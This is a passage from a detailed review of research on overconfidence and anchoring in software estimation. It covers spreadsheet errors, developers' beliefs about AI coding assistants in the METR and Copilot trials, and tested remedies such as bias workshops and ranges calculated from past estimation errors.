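| 1,000 | 11% | 13% | 13% | 21% |
| 900 to 1,100 | 74% | 1% | 69% | 55% |
| 500 to 1,500 | 9% | 55% | 17% | 15% |

Most respondents still called the range of 900 to 1,100 hours the most accurate after learning that the actual effort lay outside it. About half called the range of 500 to 1,500 the least accurate, although it contained the actual effort in both cases. But respondents distrusted the most precise estimate, a single figure of 1,020 hours, more than any other, perhaps because it looked like a sum of small tasks that nobody had checked for uncertainty.

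Respondents had to pick one estimate and knew nothing else about the developers. The survey offered no range between the narrow one and the very wide one, so it doesn't show how wide a range managers will tolerate. None of the estimates came with a confidence level.

People outside software judge a forecast range differently once they know the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 250 Americans about two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow, one saying 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km. Before the eruption, 88% thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty. When the lava flowed 45 km, participants rated the narrow forecast 3.2 for correctness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the wide one 5.3.

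The results may differ partly because the lava had gone well beyond the narrow range, whereas 1,200 hours is fairly close to 1,100. But in a similar experiment about a flood, participants rated a forecast of 4 to 7 km much lower than one of 2 to 9 km, even though the water reached 8 km, just outside the narrower range. The wording of the question may matter more. Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was, while Jørgensen asked which developer's estimate was the most accurate. A software manager might well say that "900 to 1,100" was incorrect and still prefer to work with the developer who gave that estimate.

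### Weighing the causes

The explanation with the best experimental support is that developers misread confidence levels. When professionals were randomly assigned different confidence levels, they gave nearly the same ranges, so some of those ranges must be wrong for the level requested. This doesn't explain why the ranges are usually so narrow, because developers who ignored the percentage could instead have given ranges that were too wide at every level.

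The rewards for narrow ranges might explain this. Managers say they prefer narrow ranges and associate them with competence. That association has some basis, since the experts in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment often gave narrower ranges that were closer to the truth. But these studies don't show that developers narrow their ranges for this reason. The evidence on motives is an interview remark, while the experiments measured the preferences of the people who receive estimates. A direct test would randomly tell some developers that their manager will see the range and others that it will stay private.

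Rewards from managers also can't be the whole explanation. The people who answered questions about IBM and the university had no manager to impress, yet their hit rates were about 40%. They may still have had what McKenzie and colleagues describe as a general wish to give informative answers.

Missing records help explain why developers keep giving ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen and colleagues searched more than 100 projects and found usable records in only three, so most developers could make this mistake for years without finding out. Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are among the few groups reported to avoid overconfidence, and all of them make many similar predictions and learn the results quickly. They also differ from developers in other ways, and the search did not compare companies that keep records with companies that don't. Still,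 the professionals given 30 maintenance tasks did better on the last ten than on the first ten, which suggests that seeing outcomes helps.

Records of past estimates and actual effort would also give the confidence percentage a meaning. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg build ranges from the accuracy of a company's earlier estimates, so that a 90% range would have covered 90% of similar past work. Without such data, a developer has no obvious way to tell 80% confidence from 98%, and little reason to try. Everyone can see that a range is wide on the day of the estimate, but it takes many finished tasks, with the hours logged under the same headings, to see that a developer's ranges are too narrow.

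## Are developers overconfident about their code and their tools?

Developers are often overconfident about their code and tools, but not always. In experiments, people have been far too confident that their spreadsheets were correct. Programmers with an early AI assistant rated their code as more secure than programmers without one rated theirs, although it was usually less secure. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI tools had saved them time, but the tools had slowed them down. In an earlier trial, though, programmers underestimated how much an AI assistant had helped.

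### Confidence in spreadsheets

Like programs, spreadsheet formulas can contain mistakes, but the people who write them rarely test them. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 business students to turn a word problem into a two-year income statement. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 in groups of three. The students then estimated the probability that they had made an error.

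The students who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that their spreadsheet contained an error, but 86% of their spreadsheets did. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who had been among the few to get it right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

Students working in groups estimated a 13% chance of making an error, and 4 of the 15 groups (27%) made one. This gap was smaller than for students working alone because the groups made fewer errors, not because their members were less confident. With so few groups, chance could explain the difference between 13% and 27%. Panko found it highly significant because the test treated the 27% as an exact figure.

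Experience may not prevent overconfidence. Panko describes a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, yet the developers were "quite confident" on average.

### Telling people how often others fail

Panko then tested whether a warning would help. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, an income statement and a bid for building a wall. Before they started, 28 of them read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the income statement and 40% on the wall bid. The other 27 did not see these figures.

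| | Income statement, no warning | Income statement, warning | Wall, no warning | Wall, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of an error, before starting | 40% | 60% | 34% | 53% |
| Expected chance of an error, after finishing | 30% | 52% | 31% | 34% |
| Spreadsheets with errors | 85% | 68% | 52% | 46% |

The warning made students less confident before they started (p = 0.008 for the two tasks together). Confidence then rose in both groups as they worked. Panko had predicted this rise, on the theory that people who catch some of their own errors come to feel they are good at it. By the end, the warning had almost no effect on what students thought of their wall spreadsheets.

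The evidence that the warning improved the work is weaker. Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 unwarned students (7%). The reported p-value of 0.040 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.08. The warned students still expected fewer errors than they made.

Panko also asked the students for the chance of an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5%. A correct income statement had 42 cells. If each independently had a 12.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.875⁴², or 99.6%. The students' estimates for the whole spreadsheet were far lower. Tversky and Kahneman's example of a project with seven steps involves the same mistake of not allowing enough for the number of things that can go wrong.

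### Security with an early AI assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied how confident people were that their code was secure. They gave 47 people, most of them university students, five short programming tasks in which a careless solution would leave a security hole. They randomly chose 33 who could use an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web.

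The group with the assistant gave fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. For encrypting text, 21% of their answers were secure, compared with 43% in the other group. The figures were 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to files, and 36% and 50% for adding an entry to a database. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed. Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

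One participant's work shows how this could happen. The assistant produced a message-signing function that lacked a line needed to load a library. The participant added the line, wrote tests to check that the function worked, and submitted it when they passed. The function worked but was insecure, which such tests cannot reveal.

The difference in security is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also report that participants with secure answers trusted the assistant less. On the message-signing task, their average rating was 1.0, compared with 3.53, but the 1.0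 is a single rating because only one of the 33 people with the assistant answered that task securely.

Participants rated their confidence on an agreement scale, not as a probability, so their ratings can't be used to calculate how overconfident either group was. The experiment shows only that people with this assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant used Codex, an early model that often answered in JavaScript or Go when participants wanted C, so the security rates provide little evidence about current assistants.

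### Did AI save time?

A developer can check whether code works, but it is much harder to know how long a task would have taken with different tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested developers' beliefs about this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

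Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers measured forecasts, actual times and later beliefs separately:

- Developers listed their tasks in advance and made two forecasts for each, one for working with AI and one for working without it. On average, they expected about 112 minutes without AI and 85 with it, a reduction of 24%.
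- Only then did the researchers decide at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers reported the hours they actively worked, including any changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens.
- After the study, each developer answered one question about how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 meant twice as slow. The average, weighted by each developer's number of tasks, came to a 20% reduction.

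The tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues estimated this by fitting log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI), where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change is e^β − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for task difficulty, which matters because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Without this adjustment, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average.

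Errors in the developers' reported hours do not seem to have caused the result. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports.

The evidence that developers overestimated the benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The interval for the slowdown starts just above zero, so the true effect could have been very small. But developers believed on average that AI had given them a 20% reduction, which is far outside the interval and would have been wrong even if AI had made no difference. Outside experts were further off, with the 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction on average and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

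No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for working faster. Their forecasts may also have anchored their later estimates, since the average estimate of 20% was close to the average forecast of 24%. The trial did not test either explanation.

### A trial in which people guessed too low

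An earlier trial found the opposite error. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript and paid them more for finishing sooner. Forty-five, chosen at random, could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

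Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%. Peng and colleagues call this an underestimate, and it may be larger than it looks. Someone who is 35% more productive needs 1 ÷ 1.35, or 74%, of the original time, a reduction of 26%. If the participants meant their answer literally, they noticed less than half of the time they had saved.

The control group's answer casts doubt on what these estimates measure. Its members had not used Copilot for the task, but after watching a one-minute video about it, they guessed how much it would have helped, and their average guess was also 35%.

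| Trial | Prediction without having used the tool on the task | Belief after using it | Measured change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2022 | 35% more productive (control group) | 35% more productive | 56% less |
| METR, early 2025 | 24% less time | 20% less time | 19% more |

Participants in the two trials held similar beliefs, although the measured effects were very different. They may have been reporting a general impression that AI helps a fair amount, which their own experience did little to change. This would fit Moore and Healy's theory that people with poor information stay close to what they expected beforehand. Such people would overestimate a tool that helps little and underestimate one that helps a lot. Two trials with different participants can only suggest this pattern.

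Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, attributes the opposite errors to differences in task complexity. Building a small web server is a self-contained exercise, while METR's developers worked in projects averaging more than a million lines of code. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also used different tools, and METR's participants knew their projects so well that an assistant could help them less. They were also paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by hurrying.

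### Newer tools and newer measurements

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and does not describe current tools. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models and found that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

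METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By then, many developers were using agents, AI tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time taken by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

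METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Participants who used agents had trouble reporting their hours because they often did something else while an agent worked.

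The missing tasks are probably those on which developers expected AI to help most. If they were right, the trial left out some of the largest gains. But the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt developers' expectations, and a trial without these tasks cannot test them.

Company data can avoid the problem of people refusing to take part. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared work at 718 firms before and after they adopted AI tools. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents sped up work only in projects new to AI, but made code more complex whether or not the project had used AI before. A developer could therefore be right that AI speeds up writing code and still overestimate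 what the team gains, because much of the extra work falls on reviewers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had direct access to the company, but the assessment did not settle the matter either. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of what METR had found most informative.

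### What people report and what researchers measure

Survey respondents still give large estimates of how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for work that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as an interactive data display their project does not need.

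Nobody measured these respondents' output, so the survey cannot show how accurate their estimates were. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

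Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found a similar difference between perceived and measured results in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of 45 papers on AI coding assistants. Among the 167 results on productivity, 71% of those based on people's perceptions were positive and 7% were negative. Of those based on objective measures, 54.5% were positive and 14% were negative.

This difference does not show that 71% is too high, because the perceptions and measurements mostly come from different people and concern different things. Some questionnaires also make harm hard to report, since a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed either no change or a loss. Wittig and colleagues call their statistical tests exploratory, partly because they often treated several results from one paper as independent.

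A better test compares people's beliefs about their work with measurements of that same work. According to METR, the 2025 trial was the only field experiment on AI and productivity to do this. We therefore don't know whether developers still overestimate the time AI saves them, or whether the tools have improved enough to make their earlier beliefs true.

### What kind of error is this?

The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged an average effect, which is a different error from overprecision. METR could not have detected overprecision, because it asked for single numbers without ranges or confidence levels. A developer who answered that AI had saved 20% of their time might have been certain of it, or might have thought it quite possible that AI had slowed them down slightly.

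The error is closer to optimism, because the best guess was wrong in a favourable direction. Developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, as the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings. People can rank their tasks well and still be wrong about the average, because a correlation does not change if every forecast is too low by the same percentage.

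A developer could also make this error while giving perfectly calibrated ranges. Suppose nine in ten of her tasks with AI fall within her 90% ranges. She may still be wrong that AI saves her a fifth of her time, because that depends on how long the same tasks would have taken without it. She could eventually learn from a log of her hours if her ranges were too narrow, but not how much time AI saved, because the log has only one time for each task, either with AI or without it.

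## What reduces anchoring and overconfidence?

The best protection against anchoring is to keep irrelevant numbers out of estimators' sight. The best-tested remedy for ranges that are too narrow is to calculate them from past estimation errors. Training about biases also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Researchers have tested group discussion and feedback on so few people or projects that their value is still uncertain. Each method addresses a particular error, so a team that stops an anchor from influencing its best guess may still give ranges that are far too narrow.

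### A workshop just before the question

Shepperd and colleagues gave 118 developers a two-to-three-hour workshop on judgement biases immediately before the question about lines of code per hour. The developers saw examples of anchoring, overconfidence and other biases from psychology, tried an example task that gave them some personal feedback, and discussed how biases affect estimates. The workshop could work if people who know about a bias notice and correct for it.

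The researchers compared 102 of these developers with 170 who had answered the same question without a workshop. They left out Nepal, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, where the answers were unusually high or low. The table gives trimmed means, with trimmed standard deviations in brackets.

| Lines of code per hour | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| After the high anchor (200) | 86.4 (58.5) | 31.4 (22.2) |
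| After the low anchor (1) | 13.1 (14.1) | 10.2 (10.3) |
| Difference | 73 | 21 |
| Ratio | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Difference ÷ standard deviation | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The workshop weakened the anchoring effect but did not remove it. Developers who attended still gave answers three times as high after the high anchor as after the low one. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The difference between the two anchor groups in lines per hour fell by 71%, and the ratio between their answers fell by about half. The standardised difference, calculated from the published figures with equal weight for both groups, fell by only 29%.

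It fell less because the spread within the groups also shrank, which Shepperd and colleagues count as a second benefit of the workshop. But the standard deviation after the high anchor was about 70% of the mean with or without the workshop, so the spread probably shrank mainly because the answers were lower.

The paper's summary reports a d of 1.19 for the anchors and describes the workshop as substantially reducing their effect (d = 0.72). The second figure compares everyone who attended the workshop with everyone who did not, whichever anchor they saw. It is easily misread as the anchoring that remained. Attending lowered the average answer by 25.6 lines an hour (95% confidence interval 15.5 to 35.7). A workshop that lowered the high answers and raised the low answers by the same amount could remove anchoring completely and still produce a d of 0 in this comparison.

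The researchers randomly assigned the anchors but not the workshop. All 18 New Zealanders attended it and none of the 48 Romanian developers in the comparison did, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the only difference was that the New Zealanders wrote code more slowly, their answers should have been lower by a similar proportion after both anchors, and the ratio would have stayed near 6.6. Its fall to 3.1 suggests that the workshop reduced anchoring.

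Whether the benefit would last is much less clear. The developers had heard about anchoring earlier the same day, and a question about 200 lines an hour closely resembles a textbook example. They might not recognise a customer's figure in an email as an anchor a month later. Shepperd and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts and think it may well be temporary. They also describe earlier results on bias training as mixed, including a study of oil and gas judgements in which awareness reduced overconfidence but not anchoring.

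### Teaching architects to look for alternatives

*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) tested training against fixation on a solution. The participants had made decisions about software architecture, the main structure of a system. The main experiment had 16 pairs, eight of students and eight of practitioners, and the members of each pair had worked on the same system. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended a one-hour workshop while the other had a break.

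The workshop taught participants to list several solutions before choosing one, name at least one drawback of each, and name at least one risk. Listing alternatives is meant to keep people from considering only their first idea. After a meal break, the members of each pair separately spent up to half an hour suggesting improvements to their system while thinking aloud. Researchers who did not know who had attended the workshop then labelled the statements.

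| Average per person | No workshop | Workshop | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements showing anchoring | 4.13 | 2.75 | 0.041 |
| Statements showing optimism | 3.13 | 1.13 | 0.040 |
| Share of arguments that were biased | 49.9% | 23.1% | 0.0008 |

The evidence for the first two results is weak. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that a workshop makes things worse, would roughly double the p-values to about 0.08. One practitioner also made 23 of the 50 optimistic statements in the group without the workshop. Leaving out the pair that includes this practitioner reduces the averages to 1.8 and 0.9.

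The fall in the share of biased arguments is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came mostly from an increase in unbiased arguments. People who attended gave about twice as many unbiased arguments (16.5 against 8.1) and about a third fewer biased ones (5.1 against 7.8). If the number of unbiased arguments had not changed, the biased share would have fallen only to about 39%.

The workshop may also have reduced the number of statements labelled as anchoring without improving participants' decisions. It had just taught them to mention alternatives, and the researchers could label a proposal as anchoring when the speaker gave no reason for it and mentioned no alternative. Nobody judged whether the proposed architectures were any better. Because the other group only had a break, the experiment also can't show that the content of the workshop mattered.

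In one pair of practitioners, the workshop seemed to backfire. The one who attended made 23 biased statements, and the other made six. Borowa and colleagues suspect that the attendee tried to cover too much, discussing 19 decisions while the other discussed nine. Among the students, the one whom the workshop helped least had already read Daniel Kahneman's popular book on biases and was confident of knowing the subject.

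### Keeping irrelevant information away from estimators

Estimators who never see a misleading number can't be influenced by it. Anchoring experiments show how much this helps, because their control groups estimate without seeing the anchor. In the customer experiment, for example, the low figure cut the average estimate by 78%, even though estimators were told to ignore it.

A weaker remedy is to leave the text in the specification but mark it as irrelevant. Jørgensen tested this with 171 Java developers, using four versions of a specification: one without irrelevant information, one with it, one with the irrelevant parts highlighted, and one treated with what he calls the "black-ink method". He published the results as a chart without numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear. In a 2008 talk, *How to avoid impact from irrelevant and misleading information*, he concluded that black ink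 "may help, but not very much". Estimators who cross out the text themselves have to read it first, and by then it may already have influenced them.

Jørgensen and Grimstad (2008), in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, reach the same conclusion about other partial remedies. Formal estimation models, better analysis of the specification and more careful selection of estimators all helped, but none eliminated the influence of misleading information. They recommend a process that keeps it away from the estimators. Jørgensen describes the steps:

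1. Someone who will not make the estimate prepares a version of the specification without irrelevant or misleading material, or rewrites that material in neutral terms.
2. The estimators use this version to estimate the most likely effort, both by looking back at similar projects and by breaking the work into parts. Anyone who knows what answer the client or manager wants stays out.
3. The estimators read the less important information that was left out, and change the estimate only if they have a very good argument.

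If the estimate is more than the client can pay, the team removes or simplifies features instead of lowering it. In the last step, estimators see some of the left-out material, but only after they have settled on their own estimate, which may protect them by acting as an anchor.

Jørgensen and Grimstad illustrate how the process might lead to more realistic estimates, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with ordinary practice. The process also depends on the judgement of the person who prepares the specification, who might remove something useful, such as a competent colleague's estimate. This person cannot remove some anchors, such as a budget mentioned at a meeting or a developer's own estimate for another task an hour earlier.

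### Discussing the estimate in a group

Group discussion could reduce optimism because people remember different parts of the work. Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, reports a test of this with 20 professionals in five teams. This is the experiment at the Norwegian e-commerce company whose project took about 2,400 hours. The two accounts give the same 20 individual estimates and five team estimates, so they count as one piece of evidence.

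The participants first worked alone for 45 to 60 minutes, and each team then had about an hour to agree on an estimate. Afterwards, everyone gave a personal opinion again.

Individual estimates averaged 1,088 hours before the discussion, and the teams agreed on 1,548 hours on average (one-sided p = 0.024, d = 1.25). In four of the five teams, the agreed figure was higher than the average of the members' own estimates. Most people seem to have been persuaded rather than giving way, since their personal estimates afterwards averaged 1,424 hours. One developer estimated 220 hours both before and after, although the team had agreed on 1,550.

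Psychologists have often found that discussion makes a group's initial leaning more extreme, which would have made these optimistic people even more optimistic. Moløkken-Østvold thinks the opposite happened because the members had different roles and could combine their lists of activities. Five participants said they had forgotten activities when working alone, and some teams identified work that none of their members had listed. A team of only developers might have gained less.

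The experiment had no group that spent the second hour thinking alone, so some of the increase may have come from extra time with the specification, during which anyone might remember more work. The team estimates also remained too optimistic, averaging about a third below the actual effort.

These teams did not see an anchor, so the experiment did not test whether discussion reduces anchoring. Discussion could make anchoring worse if the first person to speak names a number. Planning poker is designed to prevent this by having everyone reveal their estimates at the same time. It resembles the older Delphi technique, in which experts exchange estimates anonymously through a moderator. Moløkken-Østvold cited a review of forecasting research that found Delphi groups more accurate on average than groups that simply talked, but knew of no thorough test of the technique for estimating software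 effort.

The professionals at the e-commerce company also wrote down their own estimates before talking, but every team did this, so the results can't show whether it helped. Planning poker can only protect people from their colleagues' numbers. If the customer's budget is on the first page of the specification, everyone may be anchored before they estimate.

### Combining several people's ranges

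A team can also combine its members' ranges by calculation. In *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, Jørgensen and Moløkken compared the results of two such calculations with the ranges that the same five teams had agreed on in discussion.

| How the team's range was formed | Ranges containing the actual effort | Mean relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the minimums and average of the maximums | 0 of 5 | 0.64 |
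| Lowest minimum to highest maximum | 2 of 5 | 1.85 |
| Agreed in discussion | 2 of 5 | 0.60 |

Averaging best guesses helps when some are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel out, but here all 20 guesses were too low. Averaging is even less useful for ranges that are too narrow, because the combined range is exactly as wide, in hours, as the average member's range.

Taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum from a team's estimates widens the range. The combined range includes every member's range, so it contains the actual effort at least as often as any one member's does. But it can also become too wide to use. One team's combined range ran from 400 to 4,000 hours.

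Jørgensen and Moløkken favour discussion because it matched this hit rate with ranges a third as wide. That is reasonable, but the tie of two hits each depends on a single project. If the project had taken 1,400 hours, discussion would have led by five hits to four.

### Calculating ranges from past errors

Another approach takes the width of the range out of people's hands. For each task that a company has finished, Jørgensen and Sjøberg calculate an error that treats overestimates and underestimates evenly:

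- If the task took longer than estimated, the error is (actual − estimate) ÷ estimate.
- If it took less time, the error is (actual − estimate) ÷ actual.

A task that takes three times its estimate therefore scores 2, and one that takes a third of its estimate scores −2. For a 90% range, the method drops the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the errors, then applies the lowest and highest that remain to the new estimate. If those are −0.5 and 1.5 and the new estimate is 100 hours, the minimum is 100 ÷ 1.5, or 67 hours, and the maximum is 100 × 2.5, or 250 hours. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because this company has usually estimated too low, so the method corrects for optimism as well as overprecision.

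Jørgensen and Sjøberg first tried the method on 145 finished tasks, grouped by size and by how the estimates had been made. They based each task's range on the estimation errors of the other tasks in its group. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort 85% of the time, and the 60% ranges 58% of the time. Developers who give their own ranges rarely come this close. The test was slightly too easy because the order of the tasks was unknown, so later tasks could help predict earlier ones.

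They then compared the method with the judgement of 13 professionals, who estimated ten maintenance tasks from another organisation and learned the actual effort after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own 90% ranges contained the actual effort 68% of the time, compared with 82% for ranges calculated from each person's earlier errors.

The calculated ranges were also much wider, with a median relative width of 2.8 compared with 1.3 for the professionals' ranges. To test which method used the information better, Jørgensen and Sjøberg lowered the confidence level of the calculated ranges until their hit rate matched the professionals' 68%. The median width fell to 1.7, which was still wider than the professionals' 1.3. The professionals apparently knew something about which tasks were uncertain that the calculation didn't capture, but they were worse at judging how wide a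 90% range has to be.

The calculation used only five to nine past errors per person, which is too few for a 90% range. If the next error is equally likely to take any position when ranked with the past errors, the chance that it falls between the smallest and largest of n past errors is (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1). With nine errors, that is 80%. A company needs at least 19 comparable tasks to reach 90% this way, and such records are rare.

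### Recalling past errors from memory

A company without records could ask its estimators to recall how accurate past estimates were. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Moløkken, 19 teams from one Norwegian company estimated the effort for a web-based system, giving a minimum and maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine of the teams, chosen at random, first wrote down how often similar projects had gone over or under their estimates, and by how much.

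Those nine teams remembered many overruns and almost no overestimates. On average, they thought 14% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort. But remembering this affected only the minimum, which averaged 71% of the best guess in the other teams and almost 90% in these nine. The maximum was about the same in both groups, at 150% and 146%.

The teams' ranges thus became narrower. Seven of the nine teams described a history that implied a maximum of about 200% of the estimate, but only one of those seven set a maximum that high. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimate, then set its maximum at 120% of the estimate.

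The experiment shows that the teams used their own evidence selectively, but it can't show whose ranges were right because nobody built the system. Jørgensen and Moløkken suggest that the teams wanted to appear competent to colleagues and managers, or believed they were better than the teams behind the earlier overruns. The two researchers recommend giving more detailed instructions and having a facilitator with statistical training check that the maximum fits the history. The calculation from recorded errors automatically bases the maximum on that history.

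### Asking how likely a given range is

Developers asked for a range that is 90% likely to contain the actual effort often ignore the percentage. They can't ignore it if they have to supply it themselves. In this method, the developer gives a best guess, the questioner sets a range around it, such as half to double the guess, and the developer says how likely the actual effort is to fall inside.

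Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, used this question in two studies. In the first, five student developers at the University of Oslo, selected for their skill in Java, each wrote 14 to 18 small programs. In the second, ten experienced consultants each made the same five changes to a web system. All were paid. They estimated each task before doing it and knew its actual effort before estimating the next. The table compares their average confidence with the hit rate.

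| Range around the best guess | Students, first 5 tasks | Students, last 5 tasks | Consultants, tasks 1–3 | Consultants, tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 110% | 50% sure, 16% hit | 43% sure, 8% hit | 56% sure, 7% hit | 62% sure, 35% hit |
| 60% to 150% | 82% sure, 68% hit | 80% sure, 64% hit | 80% sure, 50% hit | 81% sure, 70% hit |
| 50% to 200% | 96% sure, 92% hit | 96% sure, 88% hit | 94% sure, 60% hit | 91% sure, 80% hit |

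The students' confidence was nearly right for the widest range but far too high for the narrowest. The consultants were overconfident about all three, especially at first. Since these developers chose the probabilities themselves, they believed their estimates were more accurate than they were.

Gruschke and Jørgensen found that the reversed question doesn't eliminate overconfidence. They did not ask a comparison group for ranges in the usual way, so their studies can't show that the reversed question is better. A manager who uses it would do well to ask about wide ranges, where the students' answers were most reliable.

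### Learning from feedback

The same two studies tested whether developers learn from outcomes. A developer who is 70% sure of each estimate and finds that none comes close should become less sure. Conditions for learning were unusually good, because the tasks were small and similar and developers saw the results immediately. On an ordinary project, the result may come months later and be mixed up with the effects of changes to the plan.

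The students did not improve as a group. They were overconfident about the narrowest range by 34 percentage points on the first five tasks and 35 points on the last five. The gap between the consultants' confidence and their accuracy shrank for all three ranges, mainly because their estimates improved. Their average error fell from 74% to 28% as they got to know the system, but their confidence barely changed, and they learned very little about how far to trust their own estimates.

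Seeing the outcomes of their estimates can have little effect on consultants' confidence. One consultant saw all five of his tasks miss the narrowest range, yet his confidence rose from 60% on the first task to 85% on the last. Only one of the ten consultants clearly became less confident as the misses accumulated, and he said afterwards that he had become "more humble" about his ability to estimate.

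Interviews with the students suggest a reason. They tended to count a near miss as a success, such as a task that took five minutes longer than the maximum, and to dismiss very large overruns as exceptions with nothing to teach. The three who showed signs of learning had deliberately compared their confidence with earlier results, while the other two had relied mainly on what felt right. With five students, this is only a lead for further research. Several of the consultants used explicit comparisons and still did not improve.

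A longer series of tasks with feedback gave better results. Jørgensen and Moløkken report a hit rate of 64% on the first ten tasks, 70% on the next ten and 81% on the last ten. This appears to be the experiment with 30 maintenance tasks, though with twelve professionals instead of fourteen. Even after 20 rounds of feedback, the professionals still missed twice as often as they should have. The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from growing familiarity with the tasks or from an easier final ten.

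More practice and a direct reminder are not always enough to correct overconfidence. Jørgensen and Sjøberg had their 13 professionals count their own hits after seven tasks and reminded them that nine out of ten ranges should be hits. Their ranges for the last five tasks still had a hit rate of 68%.

### Which methods have the best support?

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they help, which is different from how much they might help.

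| Method | Error it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withholding irrelevant information | Numerical anchoring, irrelevant text | Control groups in many randomised experiments |
| 2. Calculating ranges from past errors | Overprecision, optimism | Actual effort for 145 tasks, and for five tasks estimated by 13 professionals |
| 3. Workshop on biases | Numerical anchoring | 272 developers, but no random assignment to the workshop |
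| 4. Workshop on architecture decisions | Fixation on a solution, optimism | 16 randomised pairs, judged by what they said |
| 5. Group discussion | Optimism | Five teams and one project, no comparison group |
| 6. Repeated feedback | Overprecision | Small studies with conflicting results |
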